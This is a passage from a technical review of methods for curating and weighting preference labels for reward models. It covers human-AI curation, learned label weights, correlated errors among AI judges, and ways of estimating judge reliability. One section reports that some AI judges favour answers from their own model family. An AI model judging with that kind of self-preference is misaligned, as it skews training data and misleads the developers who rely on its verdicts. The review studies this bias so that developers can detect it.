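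For each pair of answers, AI models first wrote a description with five parts: the type of task, how objective the choice was, how controversial it was, what a good answer needed, and a guideline for judging that pair. Annotators corrected these descriptions. They had to check facts with a search engine and have an AI model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves.

The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs and ran for eight rounds, each with the same steps.

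1. The researchers train a reward model on the silver labels and keep the version that agrees best with the gold labels.
2. They run this model on the gold pairs to find where it is wrong or unsure, and retrieve similar pairs from the unverified pool.
3. For each retrieved pair, they find up to eight similar gold pairs and put them in the AI judges' prompts as worked examples.
4. Several AI models judge the pair, with the order of the answers randomised. The researchers combine repeated verdicts from each model, then combine the models.
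5. The new AI labels join the silver set and new human labels join the gold set.

The retrieval rule in step 2 depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the gold label. The number of similar pairs to retrieve is

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

A gold pair that the model gets wrong therefore brings in eight new pairs, a pair it gets right with 55% confidence brings in four, and a pair it gets right with 95% confidence brings in one. To measure similarity, the researchers convert the conversation and its description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning.

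This rule can find some of the confident mistakes that escalation methods such as RLTHF miss, because it selects pairs only by their resemblance to gold pairs that the model got wrong. If the model confidently favours long answers about doses, one gold pair that reveals the mistake is enough for the rule to select eight similar questions.

### Filtering 40 million pairs to 26 million

The second stage used no new human labels. The researchers compared each remaining pair's existing label with the prediction of the best reward model from the first stage. Where the two differed, AI judges decided, again with similar gold pairs in their prompts. The researchers trained a separate "gold reward model" on human-verified pairs only. They kept a label if it matched this model's prediction and either the best reward model's prediction or the AI judges' decision.

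Filtering left 26 million pairs. The 14 million discarded pairs were still useful because the researchers could reverse labels that the filter contradicted. They asked people to check random samples of the kept and reversed labels.

| Reward models used as the filter | Humans agreed with kept labels | Humans agreed with flipped labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two older reward models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
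| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best model and gold reward model | 86% | 92% |

The gold reward model accounts for most of the improvement. Even so, people disagreed with 14% of the kept labels in a sample. If the sample was representative, they would disagree with the labels on about 3.6 million pairs, although some of those disagreements will be matters of taste.

Flipping rejected labels makes sense only if most of them are wrong, which a developer can check with a few gold labels. In *PADMÉ* (2026), which generated preference pairs for testing AI evaluators, filtering also raised agreement between the synthetic labels and a human majority from 73.3% to 84.6%. But among 36 pairs that the first filter rejected, 14 labels were right. Flipping all 36 labels would have made 61% of them right, with a margin of error of about 16 points, so discarding them was safer.

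An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on Skywork's 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding pairs with flipped labels raised the average to 88.6. The combined verdicts of the AI judges that helped label the data scored 86.0. The judges did better than the reward models on tests of correctness and worse on most of the other tests.

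### What the human labels contributed

Adding unchecked data hardly helped. In an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs, training on another 12 million uncurated pairs produced a model no better than the initial one, which was trained only on the small seed set. Training on 290,000 curated pairs was enough to beat the previous best open model.

The researchers tested the parts of their procedure separately only in the first round, because repeating all eight rounds for every variant would have taken too long. Curation by AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the seed model. Adding similar gold examples to the judges' prompts added 0.9 points.

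Most of the value of human curation came from how people checked the answers. In another first-round test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had the AI-written descriptions, and 3.2 points under the full protocol, with search and AI tools. Each method used a different subset of pairs, and reward models trained on those subsets differed by up to 0.6 points even before relabelling. The 0.4-point gain may therefore be noise, but the 3.2-point gain is too large to be. A developer who pays for gold labels but gives annotators only a minute and no tools may see little improvement in the reward model.

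A longer test compared the procedure with a version that used AI judges and the reward model but no human guidance. It covered all eight rounds of the first stage, using the early version of the collection. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Training data | Seed | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncurated | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| AI curation only | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
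| Human and AI curation | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Human and AI curation, with flipped labels | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

AI curation gained more over eight rounds than the first-round result suggests, but human guidance still added almost five points by the end. The gap is 8.5 points when both versions include flipped labels, because flipping hardly helped without human guidance. The AI judges were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers couldn't afford to use the strongest reasoning models at scale. Current judges would probably narrow the gap, though the experiment can't show by how much.

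Automatic filtering would cost more in total than human labelling at the example prices in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which are one cent a pair for filtering and 50 cents for a gold label. Filtering 39 million pairs would cost $390,000, while gold labels for 100,000 pairs would cost $50,000. A developer with a small budget should probably save money by filtering fewer pairs, since most of the improvement depended on the gold set.

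### Learning a weight for every label

Filtering keeps or discards each label based on whether it looks correct. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) instead weight each label according to whether training on it improves the reward model's predictions of a small target set of gold labels.

1. Give every label in the large dataset a weight of 1.
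2. Train a reward model for part of a normal run, usually a tenth, multiplying the loss on each label by its weight.
3. Measure the model's loss on the gold labels.
4. Work backwards through the training steps to calculate how much the gold loss would have changed if each label's weight had been slightly higher. This number is the label's metagradient.
5. Lower the weights of labels that increased the gold loss and raise the weights of labels that reduced it. No weight can go below zero.
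6. Continue training with the new weights. At the end of the run, restart the reward model but keep the weights, and repeat the whole process several times.

A simple example of step 4 uses a reward model with one adjustable number, which is how many points it gives an answer for being longer. The number starts at zero. One cheap label favours a longer answer and another favours a shorter one, so in a training step the first raises the number by 0.05 and the second lowers it by 0.05, leaving it at zero. The only gold label favours a shorter answer, so the loss on that label rises by about 0.5 for each point the model gives for length. The metagradient is therefore 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for the first cheap label and −0.025 for the second.

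In some of the experiments, each update moved a weight by a fixed 0.1, regardless of the metagradient's size. The two weights would become 0.9 and 1.1, and the next training run would move the number to −0.01. Repeating this gradually teaches the reward model to stop rewarding length, even though the model never trains on the gold label.

A real reward model has hundreds of millions of parameters, and an early label can change the effect of every later one. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) made the calculation practical for models with up to two billion parameters. Earlier methods saved computation by calculating only one training step ahead, which Driss and colleagues found significantly worsened the results.

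### Results with learned weights

The large dataset consisted of about 155,000 votes by users of Arena, a site where people compare answers from different AI models. The main gold set covered science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), including code. Its labels came from annotators with relevant qualifications or from checking which solution to a mathematics problem was correct. Driss and colleagues used 6,796 of these pairs to learn the weights and another 6,796 for testing.

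A 0.5-billion-parameter reward model trained on the user votes had a loss of 0.663 on the STEM test pairs. Giving every answer a 50% chance would have scored 0.693, so the model had learned very little about STEM. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557, equivalent to raising the probability given to the correct label from 52% to 57% on every pair. This was a clear improvement, but the reward model was still weak.

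Loss can fall because a model becomes less overconfident, even if it ranks answers no better. In a more direct test of ranking, the reward model's average scores were used to rank the AI models that had written the answers, and this ranking was compared with one from user votes. The correlation was 0.54 without weights, 0.57 with weights learned from the usual loss, and 0.63 with weights chosen to improve the ranking itself.

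Keeping only the most useful labels worked less well than weighting all of them. On the STEM pairs, the best selection method reached a loss of 0.619, while learned weights reached 0.578. Another selection method, TracIn, chose the 10% of user votes that seemed most helpful for the gold set. A reward model trained on them had a loss of 1.74, far worse than guessing. The preferred answer was the shorter one in 81% of these pairs, compared with 40% in the full dataset, and Driss and colleagues suspect that the model learned to use length as a shortcut.

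### Mixing human and AI labels

Driss and colleagues tested mixtures by combining 45,000 user votes with 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash on different pairs. The gold set for this experiment was 3,000 user votes on prompts that needed specialist knowledge, and they used another 547 such votes for testing.

Without weights, the user votes alone gave the lowest loss, Gemini's labels alone gave the highest, and the mixture fell in between. With learned weights, Gemini's labels alone did nearly as well as the user votes, and the mixture did best. This may explain why Banerjee and colleagues' mixtures, which weighted every label equally, did so poorly.

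The result is weaker evidence about the quality of Gemini's labels than it seems. Gemini agreed with the users on 68% of pairs, but users would probably also disagree with one another on many of the other 32%. The gold labels came from the same site as the human training labels, and the researchers chose them for the difficulty of the prompt, not the expertise of the voter. This gave the human labels an advantage they might not have against a gold set made by specialists.

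Learned weights also reduced the influence of bad sources without anyone having to identify them. When the researchers added 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or saboteurs, ordinary training got worse, especially when there were few genuine votes. With learned weights, the flagged votes gradually lost influence, and performance recovered in almost every mixture.

A label can get a low weight because it is irrelevant to the trusted set, even if the grader is reliable. If the trusted set covers only STEM, for example, an accurate label about poetry may get a low weight. A developer who averages the weights by grader and reports the result as reliability would confuse relevance with reliability.

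Weighting labels individually can also undo the shrinkage that remains when each tier has a single weight. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that weighting can recover the true preference if labels for A and labels for B get different weights. In the earlier example, flips reduced a true preference of 90% for A to 66% of the labels, so recovering the 90% requires giving labels for A 4.6 times the weight of labels for B. Finding that ratio requires trusted evidence about similar pairs.

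### Should the gold labels go into training instead?

Driss and colleagues compared three ways of using STEM gold labels alongside 33,000 user votes: training on all the gold labels, using them all to learn weights, and using 250 to learn weights while training on the rest. The third method gave the lowest test loss at every gold-set size, from about 1,700 labels to 6,796.

This is plausibly because a flexible model can memorise a few hundred gold pairs without unlearning the biases it picked up from the large dataset. If the gold pairs only set the weights on the large dataset, the model has to improve by learning from different parts of that dataset, so memorising the gold labels is harder. It can still happen, because the basic method has one adjustable weight for every cheap label. In several experiments with specialist prompts, the loss on the gold set kept falling after the test loss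 had started to rise. The researchers used a separate set of 100 pairs to decide when to stop training.

The comparison with direct training is less decisive than it could be, because the paper describes direct training both as adding gold labels to the ordinary training data and as fine-tuning on them afterwards. In a single pool, gold labels would make up at most 17% of the data, whereas fine-tuning on them afterwards, as in Mallen and Belrose's experiment, would give them the final influence on the model. A developer should try finishing on the gold labels before adopting the more complicated method.

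### Reusing the weights on larger models

Learning weights takes a lot of compute because it requires several training runs and a backward calculation through each. With 77,000 user votes and the 0.5-billion-parameter model, four runs took 58 GPU-hours. Driss and colleagues therefore learned weights on this small model and reused them unchanged to train reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The weights reduced the test loss at every size.

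The researchers also replaced the separate weights with a formula that calculates a weight from embeddings of the prompt and the two answers. The formula has 4,609 parameters, regardless of the dataset's size, and did about as well as separate weights. A formula learned with 45,000 user votes and 5,000 STEM pairs still helped when they applied it to all 155,000 votes, most of which had not been used to learn it. A developer who collects labels continuously could learn the formula once and use it on each new batch, at least until the graders or the prompts change.

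All seven authors list an affiliation with Arena, which supplied the user votes, or Hiddenweights, a company that wants to automate the design of training data and reward signals. They have a commercial interest in the method's success, and most of the evidence comes from small reward models. An independent test on a current model, with gold labels from specialists who follow a careful protocol, would be more convincing.

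### Errors and gaps in the gold set

Every use of gold labels assumes that they are right. In the Skywork procedure, a wrong gold label can spread because the retrieval rule treats any disagreement between the label and the reward model as the model's error. Suppose an annotator wrongly chose the long answer to the kidney question, while the reward model correctly favours the short one. The rule then retrieves eight similar questions, the maximum, and the AI judges may receive the wrong gold label as a worked example.

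One labelling error will probably do little harm, because the other examples in the prompt will contradict it. But if annotators usually favour long answers about doses, the examples will all show the same preference. The silver labels will follow it, the reward model will learn it, and the gold reward model will help to flip correct labels in the second stage.

Gaps in the gold set are harder to notice than errors. The retrieval rule finds the reward model's weak points by testing it on gold pairs, so it can't find a weakness in a subject that has no gold pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 annotators, who prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. This was a reasonable way to get clean labels, but it left the gold set with the fewest pairs where people's preferences differ most. The researchers acknowledge that the fixed guidelines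 may also have missed minority preferences.

Learned weights have the same problem. Qu and colleagues' proof that weights can recover the true preferences assumes that every kind of pair could enter the trusted set. If dose questions make up 1% of prompts, a random trusted set of 250 pairs will contain two or three of them on average, and has an 8% chance of containing none. The weights on dose labels will then depend mostly on how those labels affect predictions about other subjects. Driss and colleagues tested their weights on the same kind of prompt they had learned them for, so their results don't show whether the reward model got worse on other kinds.

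Qu and colleagues propose a way to learn weights without gold labels. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and choose weights that keep the model's preferences the same for both versions. This may reduce random errors, but a model that always prefers the longer answer would also meet this criterion perfectly.

Held-out gold labels can't reveal an error they share with the rest of the gold set, so a developer should have different specialists label some of the test pairs, preferably with more time and better reference works. The developer should also set a minimum number of gold pairs for each important subject. Until a subject reaches that number, the developer can leave its cheap labels at their original weight instead of using gold labels from other subjects to adjust it.

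## Ranking AI judges by reliability

A developer can sort AI judges into tiers, and measuring an AI judge's reliability costs far less than measuring a person's. Combining the judges' verdicts is harder because AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, possibly as a result of training on similar data. An additional AI judge therefore adds less evidence than an equally reliable grader who errs independently.

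Every AI judge can label every pair, in both answer orders and as often as the developer likes. Once the developer has 900 gold pairs, running ten judges on all of them at one cent a label costs $90, while a single crowd worker would charge $900. Using the same pairs for every judge can also make comparisons more precise. Telling an 80% accurate judge from an 85% accurate one takes 900 pairs if their errors are independent, but about 460 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, because the judges disagree on fewer pairs and chance affects the ranking less. However, correlated errors also make the judges less useful to combine.

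### The effective number of votes

Count a judge's error on a pair as 1 if the judge is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose that every judge's error has variance v and that any two judges' errors have correlation r. The variance of the average error of n judges adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, then divides by n²:

variance of the average = [nv + n(n − 1)rv] / n² = v[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

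The average of m independent judges would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.6 count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because the total can't exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here. If two such judges are each right 80% of the time and one is wrong about a pair of responses, the other has a 68% chance of being wrong too, compared with 20% if their errors were independent.

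Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to models from seven developers. The judges decided how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other, and the majority verdict of 100 people served as the reference. *SynthAVE* (2026) used the formula on 21 judge configurations that checked labels for products sold online. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on preference pairs, including some from RewardBench.

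| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine models from seven developers | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| 21 configurations, product labels | 0.36 | 2.6 | *SynthAVE* |
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Six frontier and five small open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 | Hossain and colleagues |

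The most accurate judges shared the most errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 92% of pairs on average, but two of them made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Choosing judges from different developers may not reduce shared errors much. In the product study, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation among frontier models from different developers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

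Part of this correlation arises because some pairs are harder than others. Kohli sorted items by how much the 100 people disagreed and simulated judges who erred independently at each level of difficulty. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real panel. Differences in difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer sorting. Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what AI judges find hard, so the true share may be larger.

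A panel with more effective votes can still be less accurate if some of its judges are less reliable. The errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, so mixing the two groups raised the effective number of votes. Yet the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different developers. On pairs about safety, where the frontier judges had little advantage, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

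Reweighting didn't solve the problem in Kohli's experiment either. Dawid–Skene and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even when the weights came from the correct answers. The best single judge nearly matched the panel on one dataset (71.8% against 72.0%) and beat it on the other two, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. These judges were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, but the higher correlations among newer frontier models suggest that the problem remains.

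Hossain and colleagues also tried accounting for correlations when choosing which preference pairs to keep. Their filter scores each pair by the judges who support the majority verdict. If every two judges' errors have the same correlation, the score is the square root of the effective number of votes among those supporters. Three independent supporters then rank above four whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, which count as only 1.4 votes. The filter suited cases where most judges failed together, but not those where only a small group shared a weakness. The researchers also used a trusted sample to choose among voting rules on eight factuality datasets, and this method selected the plain majority every time.

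A simpler approach is to measure the reliability of each vote pattern directly. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. A developer with three judges can check unanimous verdicts and two-to-one splits separately against gold labels and make each a tier with its own measured reliability. This doesn't assume that the judges are independent, but the gold pairs have to resemble the pairs the judges will label.

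### Copies of one judge

Asking the same model several times produces even more correlated votes. In their July 2026 audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang formed juries from repeated runs of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. They tested them on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs that includes many in which the worse answer looks better.

| Copies of the judge | Accuracy | Expected accuracy if the copies erred independently |
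| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.463 | 0.463 |
| 3 | 0.475 | 0.445 |
| 5 | 0.482 | 0.431 |

The single judge did slightly worse than chance, so independent copies voting together would have done worse still. Instead, accuracy rose by two points, which is well within sampling error. Copies of the Qwen3 models had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so five copies are worth little more than one independent vote. With correlations of about 0.7, five copies of the stronger MiniMax models would be worth 1.3 votes.

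Repeated runs can show how consistent a judge is, and the most useful repetition swaps the order of the two answers. After the swap, the smallest Qwen3 judge reversed its verdict on 32% of pairs, and the MiniMax judges did so on 12% to 15%. Across eight judges, the more accurate ones reversed fewer verdicts (a correlation of −0.96). The measured bias from adding harmless padding to an answer was also higher for the smallest Qwen3 judge (0.55) than for the MiniMax judges (about 0.13).

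The reversal rate gives an upper limit on a judge's reliability without any gold labels. A judge that reverses its verdict when the two answers are swapped must be right in one order and wrong in the other. A judge that reverses on a share f of pairs can therefore be right at most 1 − f/2 of the time, averaged over both orders. The limit is 84% for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 93% for a MiniMax judge that reverses 14.7% of its verdicts. A low reversal rate doesn't guarantee reliability, since a judge that always picks the longer answer never reverses.

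### BT-σ

*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliable each AI judge is without using human labels. Its method, BT-σ, applies the scaled-sensitivity model to these judges. The name comes from σₖ, the paper's symbol for one divided by judge k's sensitivity.

1. Each judge compares every two answers in both orders and gives a probability for each verdict, not just a choice.
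2. The method averages the two orders to reduce position bias. If a judge gives A an 80% chance when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the combined figure is 60%.
3. It adjusts the answers' scores and the judges' sensitivities together until the predicted probabilities fit the judges' own as closely as possible.

If every judge has the same sensitivity, this procedure gives the same result as averaging their probabilities before fitting the scores. Separate sensitivities let the method discount inconsistent judges. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with 80% confidence. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle, so the best fit for this judge is a sensitivity near zero.

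The researchers used eight open-weight judges with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The main dataset, SummEval, has 16 summaries for each of 100 news articles, which people had scored on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Comparing every pair of summaries of an article in both orders on all four criteria takes 768,000 verdicts from the eight judges, which would cost $768,000 from human graders at $1 each. Topical-Chat contains replies to 60 conversations, and NovelEval contains passages that may help answer a question. The table gives rank correlations with human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement.

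| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | NovelEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all judges' probabilities | 0.452 | 0.546 | 0.436 |
| Bradley–Terry, equal sensitivities | 0.494 | 0.585 | 0.453 |
| BT-σ | 0.505 | 0.599 | 0.469 |
| Gemma 2 9B alone, better of two fits | 0.504 | 0.637 | 0.453 |

BT-σ clearly beat plain averaging, but on the two larger datasets most of the gain came from requiring a consistent ranking. Estimating each judge's sensitivity added only one to two hundredths. The best single judge did about as well as all eight together on SummEval and better on Topical-Chat, but choosing that judge required human labels, and BT-σ used none. BT-σ also slightly outperformed a version that used human labels to correct each judge's confidence.

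One sensitivity per judge was usually enough. Estimating a separate one for each criterion raised the correlation only from 0.505 to 0.506 on SummEval and from 0.599 to 0.600 on Topical-Chat. This helps developers who have few labels, but coherence and fluency are closely related qualities, so the result doesn't show that a judge that assesses politeness well will assess doses equally well.

The learned sensitivity mostly measures consistency. It had a correlation of 0.90 with how rarely a judge's preferences formed cycles on SummEval, and 0.72 with the judge's agreement with humans. A judge that gives more extreme probabilities also gets a higher sensitivity, even if it ranks answers exactly as a more cautious judge does. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges consistently favour long answers, the bias may remain in the combined ranking. The method also requires access to the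 judges' internal probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

### Dropping weak judges

BT-σ keeps weak judges but reduces their influence. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) argues that developers should generally keep weak judges. If judges err independently and their accuracies are known, adding another judge can't worsen the best possible estimate. Even a judge that is usually wrong helps, because the developer can reverse its votes.

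Li compared using all judges with using only the best five on four benchmarks. Li combined the judges' votes using weights based on each judge's measured accuracy, then adjusted the combined probability with a curve fitted to labelled pairs. Using all judges gave a lower loss on every benchmark. On RewardBench 2, the loss was 0.006 with all judges and 0.013 with the best five.

These results are hard to accept as evidence about judges. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs with objectively correct answers, the same adjustment raised the accuracy of a plain majority vote from 70.4% to 100%. Adjusting confidence adds no information about which answer is better, so it shouldn't be able to correct every mistake. The likely explanation is that the data always recorded the correct answer as answer 1, and the curve learned to choose answer 1 regardless of the judges' votes. If so, the adjusted losses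 show how quickly each method learned this.

The results before adjustment don't have this problem, and they favour dropping weak judges.

| Judges used | JudgeBench (38 judges) | RewardBench (104 judges) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All, equal votes | 70.4% | 90.2% |
| All, weighted by accuracy | 73.9% | 93.6% |
| Best five, weighted | 79.3% | 95.9% |
| Best three, weighted | 80.3% | 95.7% |

Shared errors probably explain much of the difference. A judge that is right 60% of the time gets a voting weight of 0.41, and one that is right 85% of the time gets 1.73. Five of the weaker judges have a combined weight of 2.03, so together they can outvote the better one. If those five always make the same mistakes, their combined weight should be that of a single judge, 0.41. The theoretical argument for keeping every judge still holds, but to apply it the developer would need to know how the judges'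 errors depend on one another, which takes many more gold labels than measuring each judge's accuracy.

A developer with a few hundred gold pairs should probably start with the best judge, then add another only if the combination does better on held-out pairs.

### When weighting helps

Reliability weights make little difference when judges are about equally good. *AGORA* by Ahn (2026) offers a way to predict this before collecting human labels. It covers ratings of single answers, not preference labels. The chance that a judge gives an answer of quality θ a rating of at least k is

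σ(βθ − cₖ)

where β is the judge's sensitivity and cₖ is the judge's own threshold for that rating, which allows for harsh and lenient judges. The method estimates the answers' quality and the judges' parameters together, and a prior pushes the sensitivity of uninformative judges toward zero. On a five-point scale, each judge has five parameters, compared with 25 entries in a Dawid–Skene confusion table, so the method copes better with small datasets.

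Ahn measures uneven agreement by averaging each judge's correlations with the other judges, then dividing the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. If four judges each average 0.6 and the fifth averages 0.1, the result is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If all five have the same average, the result is zero and there is little for weighting to correct.

The experiments used 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several open-weight models. The main panel combined one frontier model with four weaker ones. Compared with a plain average, AGORA raised this panel's rank correlation with human scores from 0.521 to 0.556 on summaries, from 0.672 to 0.705 on conversations and from 0.416 to 0.426 on translations. For 30 random panels, the average gain was at most 0.010.

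Across another 60 random panels, gains tended to be larger when agreement was more uneven (correlations of 0.73 on summaries and 0.61 on conversations). Weighting also protected against judges that gave random ratings. As Ahn added up to eight of them, the plain average's correlation on summaries fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562.

As with BT-σ, the best single judge was competitive with weighting. Gemma 4 31B, which wasn't in the main panel, had correlations of 0.566, 0.704 and 0.432 on the three tasks, about the same as the weighted panel's. When Ahn used human labels to choose the five best judges and then weighted them, the combination beat the best single judge by 0.015 to 0.046. This supports using gold labels to exclude poor judges before weighting the rest.

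Like other estimates based on agreement, however, AGORA's weights can favour judges who share a bias over one who doesn't.

Weighting individual comparisons may help even less. On four public preference datasets, Li found that weighting comparisons by signals such as graders' English proficiency or agreement between judges changed the loss by at most 0.0002. On two others, weighting increased the loss.

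### Predicting reliability case by case

A judge that is reliable on average can still fail in some cases. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Jury-on-Demand, which predicts each judge's reliability from the text being judged.

1. People score a set of answers on groundedness (whether the source supports the answer), relevance and completeness.
2. Ten AI judges score the same answers. A judge's score counts as reliable if it falls within a set distance of the human score.
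3. For each judge, task and criterion, the researchers train a classifier to predict whether the score will be reliable. It uses features such as length, readability and topic.
4. For each new answer, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, weighted by those predictions.

The weights in the last step don't differ much. Three judges with predicted reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 get 39%, 35% and 26% of the total weight, so choosing which judges to include probably matters more than weighting them.

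The researchers tested the system on summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents. They used 60% of the human-scored data for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. For the answers, the table gives the rank correlation with human groundedness scores, averaged over ten random splits.

| Method | Correlation with human scores |
| --- | --- |
| Average of all ten judges | 0.58 |
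| Best single judge | 0.63 |
| Fixed weights from a regression | 0.65 |
| Jury-on-Demand | 0.68 |

Fixed weights produced most of the gain over plain averaging, and predicting reliability for each case added another 0.03. The advantage was larger for completeness on the ASQA dataset, where the correlation was 0.54, compared with 0.42 for the best single judge. On QASPER, it was only 0.44, compared with 0.43.

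Some judges' reliability varied with the task, which a single score would not show. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as other judges on short answers but much worse on long ones, because it often gave full marks to unsupported claims. The system learned to pick it less often for long answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best single judge of whether summaries were grounded but one of the worst at judging their completeness. These results conflict with the finding that one parameter per judge is enough, and suggest checking a judge on each important kind of case before relying on a single score.

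The system needs human scores for training, and its predictions only partly carried over to subjects missing from the training data. A developer with enough human scores could instead train a judge or reward model on them directly, which the experiment didn't test. For most developers, separate reliability estimates for a few kinds of case, such as long and short answers about doses, would be easier to check.

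### When the judge changes

Replacing or updating a judge creates a new grader, so the old judge's tier no longer applies. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive versions of MiniMax on several datasets. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only the step from the 1.7-billion to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed a statistically significant improvement, and only on two datasets. Successive MiniMax versions differed by at most 2.2 percentage points on the datasets of answer pairs.

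The benefit of a larger model also depended on the dataset. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 68% for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, the smallest scored 78% and the largest 77%. A different model did best on each of the three datasets of answer pairs.

A new version of an AI judge can be as accurate as the old one and still give different labels. If both versions are right 85% of the time but make different mistakes, they could disagree on as many as 30% of pairs. A reward model trained on labels from both versions might then learn different preferences from different parts of the data. The developer should record which version gave each label and run every new version on the saved gold pairs, which costs $3 for 300 pairs at a cent each. Rerunning a few thousand ordinary pairs also helps, because the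 developer can examine the changed verdicts for patterns such as a new preference for lists.

### Judging its own family

Many judges also rate answers from their own model family differently than other judges do. A judge may rate its family's answers higher because they are better, so a raw preference doesn't prove bias, as the work reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) shows. Researchers therefore compare a judge with other judges on the same answers, or use tasks with checkable results.

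Judges' bias toward their own answers, or those of their model family, varies in size and direction. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often large judges preferred answers from smaller models in their own families with how often other judges did. The Gemma judge preferred its family 3.8 points more often than the others did and the Llama judge 2.6 points more often, while the Qwen judge preferred its own 2.8 points less often. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. *UDA* (2025) reported self-preference ranging from −38% to +90% relative to other judges on one benchmark. The studies used different measures, so their figures aren't comparable. Comparing judges with one another also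 misses any bias they share.

Even a small preference can matter in training because it is systematic. If a judge picks its own family's answer on 53.8% of evenly matched pairs, a reward model can learn to score that family's style about 0.15 points higher. The problem mainly affects datasets that compare answers from different models. If both answers come from the same model, the preference favours neither, unless one is more typical of the family's style.

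A developer can estimate a judge's reliability separately for pairs in which exactly one answer comes from the judge's own model family. If the judge's reliability on these pairs is very different from its reliability on other pairs, a judge from another family can label them instead.

### From evaluation to training

The experiments with BT-σ, AGORA and Jury-on-Demand tested how well combined judgements match human scores, but none trained a reward model on labels weighted by judge reliability. The nearest evidence comes from Driss and colleagues, who made labels from Gemini 3 Flash more useful for training a reward model by learning a weight for each label. But all of those labels came from a single judge. The Skywork researchers combined several AI judges to label their training data, but they didn't report how weighting the judges by reliability compared with weighting them equally.

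Evaluation and training call for different ways of spending the labelling budget. To evaluate a fixed set of answers, it makes sense to have several judges rate each one. In training, the developer can send each judge different pairs. Five judges with an error correlation of 0.6 provide about 1.5 independent votes when they all label the same pair. If each judge labels a different pair instead, the five labels provide close to five independent votes' worth of information, assuming that errors on different pairs are unrelated and the pairs are equally useful. New pairs also require new answers, which adds to the cost. A reasonable plan is to have every judge label a shared sample, estimate their reliabilities from gold labels on that sample, and divide the remaining pairs among the best judges.

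Training can also magnify a mistake that hardly affects an evaluation score. A panel that is right on 95% of pairs may rank existing answers much as humans do, even if most of its errors favour long answers about doses. But a language model trained on that panel's preferences can learn to lengthen all its answers about doses. A weighting method that slightly improves rank correlation might therefore leave the most harmful error in place.

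An experiment could test this by training three reward models: one on all the AI labels weighted equally, one on the same labels weighted by judge reliability, and one on only the best judge's labels. It would then train a language model against each reward model and compare their answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides a suitable design, in which one gold-standard judge supplies the labels for training cheaper judges and also evaluates the language models trained with those judges. A test of reliability weights would also need human gold labels on a sample of the final answers, because an AI gold standard might share the cheaper judges' mistakes.

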